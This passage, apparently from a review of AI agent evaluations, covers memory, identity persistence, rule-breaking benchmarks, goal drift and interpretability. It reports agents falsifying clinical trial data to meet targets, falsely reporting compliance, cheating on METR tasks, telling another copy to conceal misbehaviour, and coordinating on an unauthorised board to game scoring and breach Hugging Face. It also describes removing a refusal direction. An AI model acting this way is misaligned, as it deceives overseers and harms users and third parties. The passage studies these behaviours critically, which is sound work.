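Results can also vary more between runs than between harnesses. An improved version of Hermes gained 0.15 on average, but the gain varied by about 0.06 between runs, so the researchers don't treat the extra 0.02 as a stable improvement.

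The matched runs are good evidence that retained state as a whole makes a difference, but they don't show which item was responsible. The logs show only that an agent's behaviour was consistent with the intended route. Xue and colleagues suggest deleting or altering a single memory and checking whether later behaviour changes. For example, a tester could change a user's saved seat preference from aisle to window. An agent that relies on the saved preference should then book a window seat.

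### Noticing changes over simulated weeks

Remembering a booking is of little use if the agent never checks whether the booking has changed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that tests with questions about past events evaluate memory only after the fact. Tests with outdated or conflicting information are closer to real use, but they rarely require the agent to act on that information or delete it.

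*VibeLifeBench* (2026) tests memory and action together. Each of its 200 tasks follows a person's affairs over a simulated period, with a median of 29 days. In one task, an agent plans a trip to Japan for a user and the user's parents. The mother's passport is too close to expiring, the father has to carry insulin, and the budget is fixed. The background material contains these facts, but nobody tells the agent to act on them.

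The simulation includes 7,453 events, of which 1,483 change the simulated world without notifying the agent. For example, a flight may be delayed, but the agent will find out only if it looks up the booking again. Automatic checks examine bookings, files, emails and replies, and award points for correct actions taken at the right time. An agent loses far more points for breaking the budget or leaking personal information than for a small oversight. The best of seven frontier models averaged 32.5 out of 100 over three runs.

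A low score shows that the system handled the whole job badly, but not that its memory failed. An agent that misses the delayed flight may have forgotten the booking, or remembered it and not thought to check it. A tester could tell which happened by asking the agent about the booking just before the delay, or by notifying it of the delay in a second run. If the agent changes the plan correctly when notified, its main problem was that it didn't check.

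The 29 days also pass on a simulated clock. The agent gets a turn only when something happens, and a typical task has 24 stages, some of which skip two quiet weeks. A good score would therefore show that an agent can keep a plan consistent through a few dozen stages of a story, but not that the same installation would still work after running for a month.

### Identity tests for agents

Some researchers use "identity" for the part of an agent's state that should stay the same, such as its name, role, goals and rules. In *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), an agent gets a written identity once and then answers 32 probes, each in a new conversation. Every time the harness starts, it loads a private file describing the agent. The paper therefore treats persistence as a property of the installed agent, not of the model's weights.

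An agent can also describe its identity consistently without acting on it. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) proposes five measures: whether an agent states its assigned identity, recalls earlier information, answers rephrased questions consistently, keeps the same self-description across sessions, and recovers from disruption. In small experiments with GPT-4o-mini, these scores didn't track how well the agent planned. In one comparison, the agent had a perfect persistence score both with and without a system for retrieving old information, but planned better without the system.

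Their persistence score has a mathematical weakness that may contribute to this. It divides the change from one session to the next by the largest change between any two sessions. With only two sessions, these changes are equal, so any change that isn't tiny gives a score close to 0. An agent that rephrases its goal would score about the same as one that abandons it.

In a later paper, Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, explain how an agent could describe a stable identity whose parts are never active together. They count a part of the identity as active at a given step if it is present in a form that can affect the model's next response, for example as text in the prompt. Suppose an agent's identity has three parts, and a tester looks at three consecutive steps:

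| Step | Name | Role | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | active | – | – |
| 2 | – | active | – |
| 3 | – | – | active |

The agent's name, role and rule are each active at some step, but never all three at the same step. If the tester asks about each one separately, the harness may retrieve the relevant part each time, and the agent will answer all three questions correctly. But if the agent then has to make a decision that depends on both its role and its rule, one of them will be missing.

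In logic, "*p* at some time and *q* at some time" doesn't imply "*p* and *q* at the same time". Perrier and Bennett base two scores on this distinction. *Weak persistence* is the share of time windows in which every part is active at least once, and *strong persistence* is the share in which all the parts are active at the same step. If one part is active only on even steps and another only on odd steps, then for windows of two or more steps, weak persistence is 1 and strong persistence is 0.

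This could easily happen in an agent that pays bills. Suppose it has a rule to ask for approval before spending more than $500, and its harness retrieves documents that resemble the current request. When someone asks about approvals, the harness retrieves the rule and the agent states it correctly. But when an $800 invoice arrives, the harness retrieves other invoices instead of the rule, and the agent pays without asking for approval.

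Perrier and Bennett prove that this kind of failure is possible, but they haven't measured how common it is. Many harnesses put the agent's name, role and rules in every prompt, which keeps all the parts active together. Perrier and Bennett's definition also leaves out anything the model learned in training, so an agent might protect private data even when its prompt doesn't mention privacy.

Strong persistence doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow its rules either. It only requires the parts to be active together at some step in the window, which may not be the step at which the agent acts. Even if the rule is in the prompt when the agent acts, the model may fail to follow it. A tester who wants to know whether the agent will ask for approval should therefore send it an $800 invoice, then check whether the rule was in the prompt when it decided and whether it asked.

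## Tests and observations of autonomy under constraints

When the $800 invoice arrives, an agent that can see its approval rule can still either ask for approval and leave the bill unpaid, or pay without asking. A benchmark that counts only paid invoices gives a higher score to the agent that pays.

### Deadlines, interruptions and authority in existing benchmarks

Few of the best-known benchmarks score whether an agent respects limits separately from whether it succeeds. *Harder Than the Task* covers 522 prominent benchmarks, drawn from two public indices, award-winning or highlighted conference papers, and the release documents of five AI companies. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, read each benchmark's paper and coded it for six features of work in organisations, including authority and timing. For each feature, the model recorded whether the paper mentioned it, built it into the benchmark,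 or reported a separate result for it.

About 60% of the papers mentioned at least one of the six features, but only 118 benchmarks (23%) contained one and 81 (16%) measured one separately. Timing appeared in 34 benchmarks. As their papers described them, 13 required steps in a set order, eight set a deadline, seven limited the number of turns or rounds, three made the agent wait for someone, two interrupted it, and one fitted none of these groups. Authority appeared in 27 benchmarks. It was a written policy in 11 of them, and only five required a particular person, such as a manager, to decide.

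These counts describe what papers report, so they miss any deadline or approval in a task that its paper doesn't mention. When the researchers repeated the coding for 40 benchmarks, the two runs agreed on 94% of the features that benchmarks contained, which shows that the coding is consistent but not that it is correct. Such features are becoming more common, appearing in one of 49 benchmarks from before 2023 and in a third of those from 2026.

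The researchers distinguish how well an agent can navigate an organisation from how it behaves there. An agent that can work out who must approve a payment could use that knowledge to obtain the approval or to bypass it.

### When the target conflicts with the rules

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested conduct directly by writing 40 scenarios in which an agent has a performance target and a reason to break a rule to reach it. In one, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite at least 50 a day. Only 30 of the 55 patients on file are eligible, because the other 25 have a laboratory result just above the limit. An agent using the model MiniMax-M2.7 decided that those 25 results might be data-entry errors and overwrote them with lower numbers to meet the target, which a test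 that counted only invitations would have scored as a success.

Four language models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counted as a deliberate violation. The 12 tested models all ran in the same simple harness. Their violation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8%.

Claude Opus 4.7's score of 0% does not rule out violations. If a model has a chance *p* of breaking the rules in a scenario, its chance of completing 40 independent scenarios without a violation is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. This is 2.5% when *p* is 8.8%, so the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.7's violation rate runs from 0% to 8.8%.

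Each scenario came in two versions, one that demanded the result ("we must ensure…") and one that only stated the target and what depended on it. Across 473 matched pairs of runs, agents broke the rules under both versions in 109 pairs, only under the demand in 50, and only under the softer wording in 30. Li and colleagues call the last group "proactive deception". But each version ran only once per model, so some of these agents may have been close to breaking the rules under either wording.

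The setting mattered much more in one comparison, where two scenarios asked agents to check experimental data against statistical thresholds and write a report. Agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for the renewal of a government research grant. A tester who had used only the grant scenario would have concluded that these models almost never falsify data.

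Newer models were not reliably better at following the rules. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found only two changes in the violation rate too large to attribute to chance. Both were increases, from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. A buyer therefore can't assume that an upgrade that raises an agent's scores on ordinary tasks will also make it better at following rules.

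The models often identified the violations as wrong when they judged their own runs afterwards, as GPT-5.5 did in 14 of its 17 cases. This makes it less likely that they broke the rules out of ignorance, but it doesn't show that they considered the rules when they acted, because the judging prompt was about ethics and the original task was to produce a result.

### Tasks that an agent can finish only by breaking a rule

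*ScopeBench* (2026) uses security tests in which the requested result lies outside the area that the agent has permission to examine. Let *M* = 1 if the agent delivers the result and *Y* = 1 if at least one of its actions goes outside the permitted area. Since it can't deliver the result without going outside,

*M* ≤ *Y*

in every run, and the pass rate can't be higher than the violation rate. An agent that passes 20% of these tasks has broken the limit in at least 20% of its runs. An agent that passes none may have stayed within the limit every time, or may have tried to go beyond it and failed. A high score is therefore bad news here, and a low one is no proof of good conduct.

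*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of dead end to study what happens when a harness pushes an agent to finish. Its 97 scenarios take place in seven invented organisations with staff directories, documents and chat. In one scenario, a research grant payment needs two signatures and has only one. The agent can use an exceptional payment option, but the procedure reserves it for resending money a bank has returned. The agent should stop and report that it couldn't pay.

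The researchers put the rule either in a document the task pointed to or in the user's own instructions. They ran each task with and without a push to finish, which consisted of instructions to keep going until the job was done and up to six automatic reminders whenever the agent stopped early. (They call this "persistence", a narrower sense of the word than carrying information and goals forward.) A program then checked whether the agent had touched the item the rule protected. The table gives the average violation rates for 12 models.

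| Where the rule appeared | No push to finish | Push to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In a document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with a push, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 such violations that a language model examined, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Perrier and Bennett describe a different failure, in which the harness never retrieves the rule. Putting the rule in every prompt would fix that failure, but these agents had already been shown the rule.

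In the grant scenario, an agent using Gemma 4 12B first tried to sign in someone else's name, and stopped when the tool rejected the attempt. After the second reminder, it noted that the exceptional option was only for returned payments, and then used it. When the user had stated the same rule, the model did not use the option after any of the six reminders.

About half of the extra violations came before any reminder, so the opening instruction to finish was enough to cause those. After 12 of the 20 violations examined for Gemma 4 26B, the agent stated in its final report that it had complied, so the agents' own reports would not have revealed every violation.

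An agent that does very little can also have a low violation rate. Lee and colleagues therefore included a third version of each scenario in which the same action was allowed. The agent using gpt-oss-20b acted least often in this version and often used no work tools at all, so some of its apparent rule-following was a failure to do the job.

These percentages all come from situations that the researchers built around a conflict. Nobody knows how common such conflicts are in real work. If one job in 200 contained one, and agents broke the rule in 43.6% of those jobs, violations would affect about one job in 460. Lee and colleagues also used only one harness and no proprietary models, so the results don't show how the leading commercial agents would behave.

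*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) separately varied the pressure to finish and the user's involvement in three tasks. It also found that the pressure led to violations when the agent couldn't complete the task within the rules, and that how much harm the pressure did depended on whether the user stayed engaged while the agent worked. A user who is still reading messages can answer a question or stop a bad action, but Lee and colleagues' agents were left alone and could not count on that.

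Training may explain some of the gap between success and rule-keeping. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks and rewarded them only for the outcome. The agents learned to solve the tasks but broke rules that made no difference to the outcome, such as a ban on repeating a request that someone had just refused. When the researchers also penalised forbidden steps, success stayed high and nearly all runs had no violations. This method requires rules that a program can check, but the results show that a developer can train success and rule-keeping separately, so a high score for one is weak evidence of the other.

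### Goal drift

An agent can also gradually depart from the objective it was given without deciding to break a rule, which is called *goal drift*. *Technical Report* (Arike et al., 2025) introduced a test for it in which an agent manages a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal might be to make a profit while news and messages push it to reduce emissions, and no stock in the test serves both aims. The report separates drift through action, such as buying the wrong stocks, from drift through inaction, such as failing to sell them after the goal changes.

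Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measured drift at each step as

*GD* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*) / *T*

where *A* is the money in stocks that fit the goal, *M* is the money in stocks that go against it and *T* is the total budget. If an agent has $80,000 of a $100,000 budget in the right stocks and $20,000 in the wrong ones, its drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.2. A score of 0 means that all the money is in the right stocks, and 1 means that it is all in the wrong ones.

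Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed zero or very little drift. The researchers then had the other models continue, for ten more steps, a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

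A model that keeps its goal when it starts from scratch may therefore lose that goal when it takes over half-finished work. Many agents start from text that another model wrote, for example when a company replaces a model in the middle of a project.

Drift scores can also reflect unclear instructions. Some agents bought the right stocks with new money but kept the wrong ones they already held. When Menon and colleagues told the models explicitly that the goal applied to existing holdings too, GPT-5-mini's drift disappeared, though most other models improved little or not at all.

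A simpler test of obedience did not predict resistance to drift. The researchers gave each model one goal in the system prompt, where a developer sets an agent's basic instructions, and a contradictory goal in the user's next message. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it was one of the models that inherited GPT-4o-mini's drift. Standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always followed the user instead, but resisted drift better in several of the other tests. The effect of an inherited run also changed when the researchers replaced the fund with a hospital emergency room.

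### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Rule-breaking can also distort a measure of ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

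METR had to decide how to count these attempts. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks, and it solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. The second column of the table shows this agent's success rate under each way of counting, and the last two columns show METR's actual estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
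|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 3/10 = 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 3/6 = 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 7/10 = 70% | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. The resulting estimate of 11.3 hours is the length of task the system can complete in the way the task requires. It may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly without one. It may also be too high if METR missed some cheating and counted it as success.

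Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the horizon. The remaining attempts gave an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, which is too wide to establish much. If the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, discarding those attempts also removes likely failures and makes the model look more able than it is.

The figure of over 270 hours describes the length of tasks on which the system can get a scoring program to accept its work. METR did not believe the model's ability extended that far. Other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not much more capable than the best existing models, and METR treated none of the three estimates as robust.

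The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although they come from the same model, harness and recorded attempts. A tester could separate ability from conduct by running the tasks twice, once with the faults repaired to measure how many tasks the system can solve honestly, and once with the faults left in place to measure how often it uses them. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how much models cheat, so the second rate would still depend on the instructions.

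### How much direction agents still need

An agent that obeys every rule may still depend on people to choose its tasks and help it when it gets stuck. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

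eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* report that, by OpenAI's figures, someone still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Fortune (2026) instead describes the four to eight hours as the time the agents took. The difference matters because a task that takes an agent five hours could be much larger than one that takes a person that long.

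The figure covers only tasks that ended in success, so it can't show how often agents would have failed without intervention. An intervention might correct a serious mistake or merely approve an expense. Agents also did little high-level planning, and Fortune quotes OpenAI as saying that people still set its research priorities. A high success rate on these tasks is therefore evidence about agents and researchers working together, and how much the agents contributed is uncertain.

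Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, let agents choose their own steps. They gave two agents the central question of one unpublished machine learning paper each. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and a budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

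They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The research team did step in three times, to repair a fault in the harness, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing.

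The agents were much worse at deciding what to do. One had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three approaches but settled on the first after five hours. When automatic reviewers criticised the basic research design, the agents added caveats to their claims but kept the design. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although they could see the balance and their instructions encouraged them to use it.

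The agents also ignored limits that they had no obvious reason to break. Both of their papers ran onto a tenth page when the conference allowed nine, which would have led to rejection without review. Kirgis and colleagues call this "instruction drift". It seems different from the violations in Lee and colleagues' scenarios, where breaking the rule was the only way to finish. Although the agents drifted from their instructions, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to hide or misrepresent results, and the agents dropped their more marketable claims when experiments contradicted them.

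Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in OpenClaw is a less likely explanation. The results are good evidence that these systems had engineering skill without the research judgement to match, but they can't show how often agents would fail on other questions.

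### What incidents can show

Some of the best-known evidence about agents' conduct comes from events that nobody planned, rather than from experiments in which researchers choose the conflicts. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board they had no permission to use. *Harder Than the Task*, drawing on METR's investigation, recounts that they were trying to game an evaluation's scoring and that this led to a breach of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's report, published that August, found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

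One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. This incident refutes the claim, which someone might have made before July, that agents would not organise themselves on this scale against their operators' wishes. It also showed that a test environment meant to isolate agents had failed to do so, which no score from inside that environment would have revealed.

An incident can't show how often the behaviour occurs, because that requires knowing how many comparable runs had no incident. The report of the breach would be the same whether it happened once in ten such evaluations or once in 10,000. The 1,200 agents are also closer to a single trial than to 1,200 separate ones, because they were exchanging messages and one agent's decision could influence hundreds of others. The fact that 700 of them joined the attack therefore doesn't mean that an agent has a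 58% chance of joining one.

The cause is also hard to establish from the incident alone. Lee and colleagues cite OpenAI's own report, which describes agents trained to persist that rarely gave up and increasingly used forbidden methods on tasks they couldn't solve. This suggests that training agents to keep going contributed to the attack. Lee and colleagues' experiment makes this explanation more plausible, because adding a push to finish increased violations while everything else stayed the same. But they used other models and applied the push through prompts, so they didn't test the effect of the training. To test that, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with the pressure to persist and one without it, and give both the same impossible tasks.

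Counts of incidents are difficult to compare over time as well. If agents misbehave *V* times and the developer detects a share *d* of the cases, the number on record is

*O* = *V* × *d*

If a model misbehaves 100 times and its developer detects 80 of those cases, the developer records 80. If the next model misbehaves just as often but hides it better, the developer may record only 40, and the model will appear twice as safe. METR raised this concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had shared incidents from its internal use of the model, including some in which the model tried to tell another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such open misconduct, but said that it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

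### Agentic and agentive systems

Both the model and the harness can affect whether an agent keeps a rule, so it can be unclear where the agent's autonomy comes from. *Critique of Agent Model* (2026) distinguishes "agentic" systems, whose competence lies in a workflow that engineers built around the model, from "agentive" systems, whose competence arises within the system itself. It applies this distinction to goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning, and argues that only agentive systems have true autonomy and can operate in the open world.

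Self-regulation is the part of autonomy that bears most directly on constraints. Suppose a company's payment tool blocks any payment above $500 that lacks approval, whatever the agent's model would otherwise do. The agent might still pay an $800 invoice in two payments of $400, which the tool would accept because its engineers only anticipated single payments above the limit. An agent that followed the purpose of the rule would ask for approval instead.

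One objection to the distinction is that users interact only with the whole system. People also rely on calendars, checklists and colleagues' signatures, and nobody concludes that they lack agency. On this view, evaluators should test the complete system and leave engineers to work out which parts make it competent.

As with the shopping agent, the objection is weaker when conditions change, because a company that replaces the model or adds a tool needs to know which safeguards will carry over. The distinction is also somewhat blurry, since pressure to finish a task can come from a prompt or from training, and *RLVP*'s penalties put rules into the model that engineers might otherwise have built into a tool.

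A tester can still separate the model's contribution from the harness's by changing one at a time. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the push to finish raised gpt-oss-120b's violations of document rules from 64.9% to 89.7%. The model stayed the same, so the increase comes from the harness. With the same push, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules, and that difference comes from the model. But both models ran in one harness, so the comparison doesn't show whether GLM 5.3 would break as few rules in another.

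## Evidence from inside the model

A researcher with access to a neural network can read and change its *weights* and *activations*. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, one for each connection. Activations are the temporary values the network's units take as it processes a particular input. By changing them, the researcher can find out which parts of the model matter, much as an evaluator can find out which part of a system matters by swapping one harness for another.

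### Probing, intervention and weight perturbation

*Probing* means training a simple predictor to read some fact from a model's activations. For example, a researcher could run a model on thousands of invoices, record its activations and train a predictor to pick out the invoices above $500. If the predictor succeeds on new invoices, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

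A hypothetical network pays small invoices and asks for approval above $500. Unit A switches on for amounts above $500 and makes the network ask. Unit B copies A, but no other part of the network uses B. A probe can detect whether an invoice is above $500 equally well from A or B. *Intervention*, which means changing activations and watching the output, shows that only A affects what the network does. Switching on A during a $300 invoice makes the network ask for approval, while switching on B changes nothing.

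If 20% of invoices exceed $500, then in the notation of causal inference

P(network asks | B is on) = 100%

P(network asks | do(B is on)) = 20%

The first line covers the runs in which B came on without intervention, which happens only when A is on too. In the second, the researcher switches B on for every invoice, and the network still queries only the large ones. The results differ because, as Thomas (2025) explains in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, conditioning on a value selects cases from an unchanged model, where the value still has its usual cause, while an intervention replaces that cause.

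Interventions can mislead too. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues disabled the parts of the language model GPT-2 that normally did a particular task and found that other parts took over. A part may therefore have been in use even if removing it changes nothing. An intervention can also put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. To reduce this risk, researchers often replace activations with those from a run on another real input instead of setting them to zero.

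*Weight perturbation* changes a connection, which can alter the network's response to every input. It shows which other behaviours a small change can produce, which gives some idea of how the network might respond to further training.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture therefore records everything the network does, and the two networks would get practically the same score even on a benchmark that tested every pixel.

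One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users chose the images they liked from a set of 15, and software randomly changed the networks behind them to produce the next generation. The site set no target. The skull's ancestors were first symmetrical patterns, then something like a face. For the second network, the researchers rearranged the evolved network into regular layers and gave it new random weights. They then trained it to reproduce the skull using *gradient descent*, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the output.

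Because the inputs are positions, the researchers could also draw each unit's activations as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted. Different units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves became symmetrical only at the output.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made an eye wink. In the trained network, every weight they varied distorted the skull in ways with no apparent meaning, nearly always breaking its symmetry.

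Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do what one part could do, such as drawing the two halves of a symmetrical face, and entangled because changing one feature also disturbs unrelated ones.

The researchers also changed many weights at once in random directions. The evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways, and the trained one still broke up. This makes it less likely that the trained network does represent symmetry but spreads it over so many units that pictures of single units miss it.

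The cause of the difference is less certain, because the two networks differed in several ways. One grew from a simple start under human selection, while the other had a fixed size and a fixed target. In an earlier study, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary method to try to reproduce finished Picbreeder images without human selection. The networks were much larger than the originals, which suggests that a fixed target matters. Kumar and colleagues accept that other ways of using gradient descent might avoid the problem.

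Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models have it too. Much of their evidence comes from behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese it answered 10 every time instead of 9. This suggests that it had no single procedure for adding objects. GPT-4 answers both questions correctly, and Kumar and colleagues say that it may have acquired such a procedure or may merely have separate methods that cover more cases. If the hypothesis is compatible with both GPT-3's failure and GPT-4's success, tests of this kind can't settle whether it is true.

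Researchers would have to look inside large models, where they can't draw a unit's response to every possible input. Large models also learn from far more varied data than a single picture, which might lead them to merge duplicated procedures. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing this by training a network on two skull pictures, then four, then many more, but they haven't done so. Thomas argues on mathematical grounds that training a model only to minimise its errors leads to fractured representations, but leaves the experiments for later work.

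### Equal accuracy, different circuits

The two skull networks came from very different processes, but He and colleagues, who proposed the information distance D*, found differences even among networks they had trained the same way. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six internal units, to report the parity of a string of bits, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy.

The researchers looked for the units that carried the parity by running a network on the first three bits of two different strings. Suppose one string starts with 100, which has an odd number of 1s, and the other with 110, which has an even number. The researchers copy some units' activations from the second run into the first, then continue the first run with 010. Without the copying, the network should output "even", because 100010 has two 1s. If it outputs "odd", the correct answer for 110010, the copied units carried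 the parity.

For each network, He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units for which copying worked more than 90% of the time across all 512 combinations of bits. They call this set a *circuit*. The circuit had two units in 10 networks, three in 19 and four in one. Networks with perfect scores therefore differed even in how many units carried the answer.

The researchers then studied GPT-2 and five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The models had to complete sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives someone a drink, so the next word should be "Mary". The models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. Here the components were *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text. At a threshold of 90%, GPT-2 needed three of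 its 144 heads and each of the other five models needed two. At 95%, some of the five needed two and others three.

These counts exaggerate small differences. If the best pair of heads works 95.1% of the time in one model and 94.9% in another, the first model's circuit has two heads at the higher threshold and the second's has at least three. In one model, the circuit went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

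He and colleagues also tested 223 claims about seven larger language models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. A typical claim was that some set of at most three heads would work more than 90% of the time. They searched for promising sets, ran a pilot study, and then recorded each claim and how many interventions they expected it to need before starting the main test. They established 220 of the claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of the counts fell within the range they had predicted. The method limits the probability of accepting a false claim to 5%.

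This shows that researchers can establish a specific claim about a working language model with a known risk of error, and can estimate beforehand the resources they will need. It doesn't show that researchers' guesses about mechanisms are right 99% of the time, because He and colleagues tested claims that the pilot study had already supported and that they had the resources to check.

Researchers usually test many sets of heads on the same prompts and report the best result. This is less reliable because it favours sets that did well by luck. When He and colleagues simulated this practice, it supported claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

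Showing that no smaller circuit exists takes more work, because the researchers have to rule out every smaller set. They did this for several models, including three Qwen2.5 models that recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads, and the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models each needed exactly three.

The same method worked on refusal, a behaviour that matters for safety. In five models that normally refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests, removing a single direction from the activations cut refusals to at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. A refusal rate alone would not have shown that refusal depended so heavily on one easily removed direction.

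### Good directions from a bad map

A model may also need an accurate picture of its subject, which researchers call a *world model*. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for one in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* by training transformers on routes between places in Manhattan. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some from random walks.

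Two common tests suggested that the models had learned the map. Nearly every turn they chose was legal, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations. But choosing legal moves can take very little knowledge. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop disks until the board is full. Because columns are rarely full, a program that keeps no record of the board and chooses columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

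They therefore checked whether each model treated two routes alike when both led to the same intersection and had the same destination, since a real map allows the same continuations from there. The table shows how often each model did so, and how often it completed a legal route when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with other legal ones.

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Treats matching routes alike | Legal routes, no detours | Legal routes, 10% detours |
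|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 92% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The map the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's directions contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map. The map they reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

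An inconsistent map didn't always make a model fragile. The random-walk model treated two routes to the same situation differently half the time, but it still completed 97% of its routes when half its turns were detours. In another test, it was very good at recognising when two routes led to different situations, which may have helped it recover.

The tests that exposed these faults used only the models' outputs, while the probe used their activations and gave a more favourable result. The probe correctly showed that the location could be read from the activations, but not whether the models used it consistently. A well-designed test of behaviour can therefore reveal more about a mechanism than a weak test of activations.

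Vafa and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on puzzles about who sits where. It solved all of them, but when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it treated them alike only 21% of the time. The researchers can run these tests only where they know the possible states and the rules for moving between them, as in a game or a street map, so the tests can't yet cover most of what people ask language models to do.

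### A workspace inside Claude

The studies above mostly found that good scores can conceal differences or faults. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reported a form of organisation that scores could not have revealed. The idea comes from *global workspace theory* in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read.

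To look for something similar in Claude, the researchers measured how small changes to a middle layer's activations affect the words the model produces, either immediately or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(middle layer)

Here *h* stands for the activations, and each derivative measures how much the final layer changes when the middle layer changes slightly. Multiplying a middle layer's activations by *J* converts them into the final layer's terms, so the model's usual output step can turn them into words. The result is a list of words the model is disposed to say in many contexts, even if it doesn't say them in this one.

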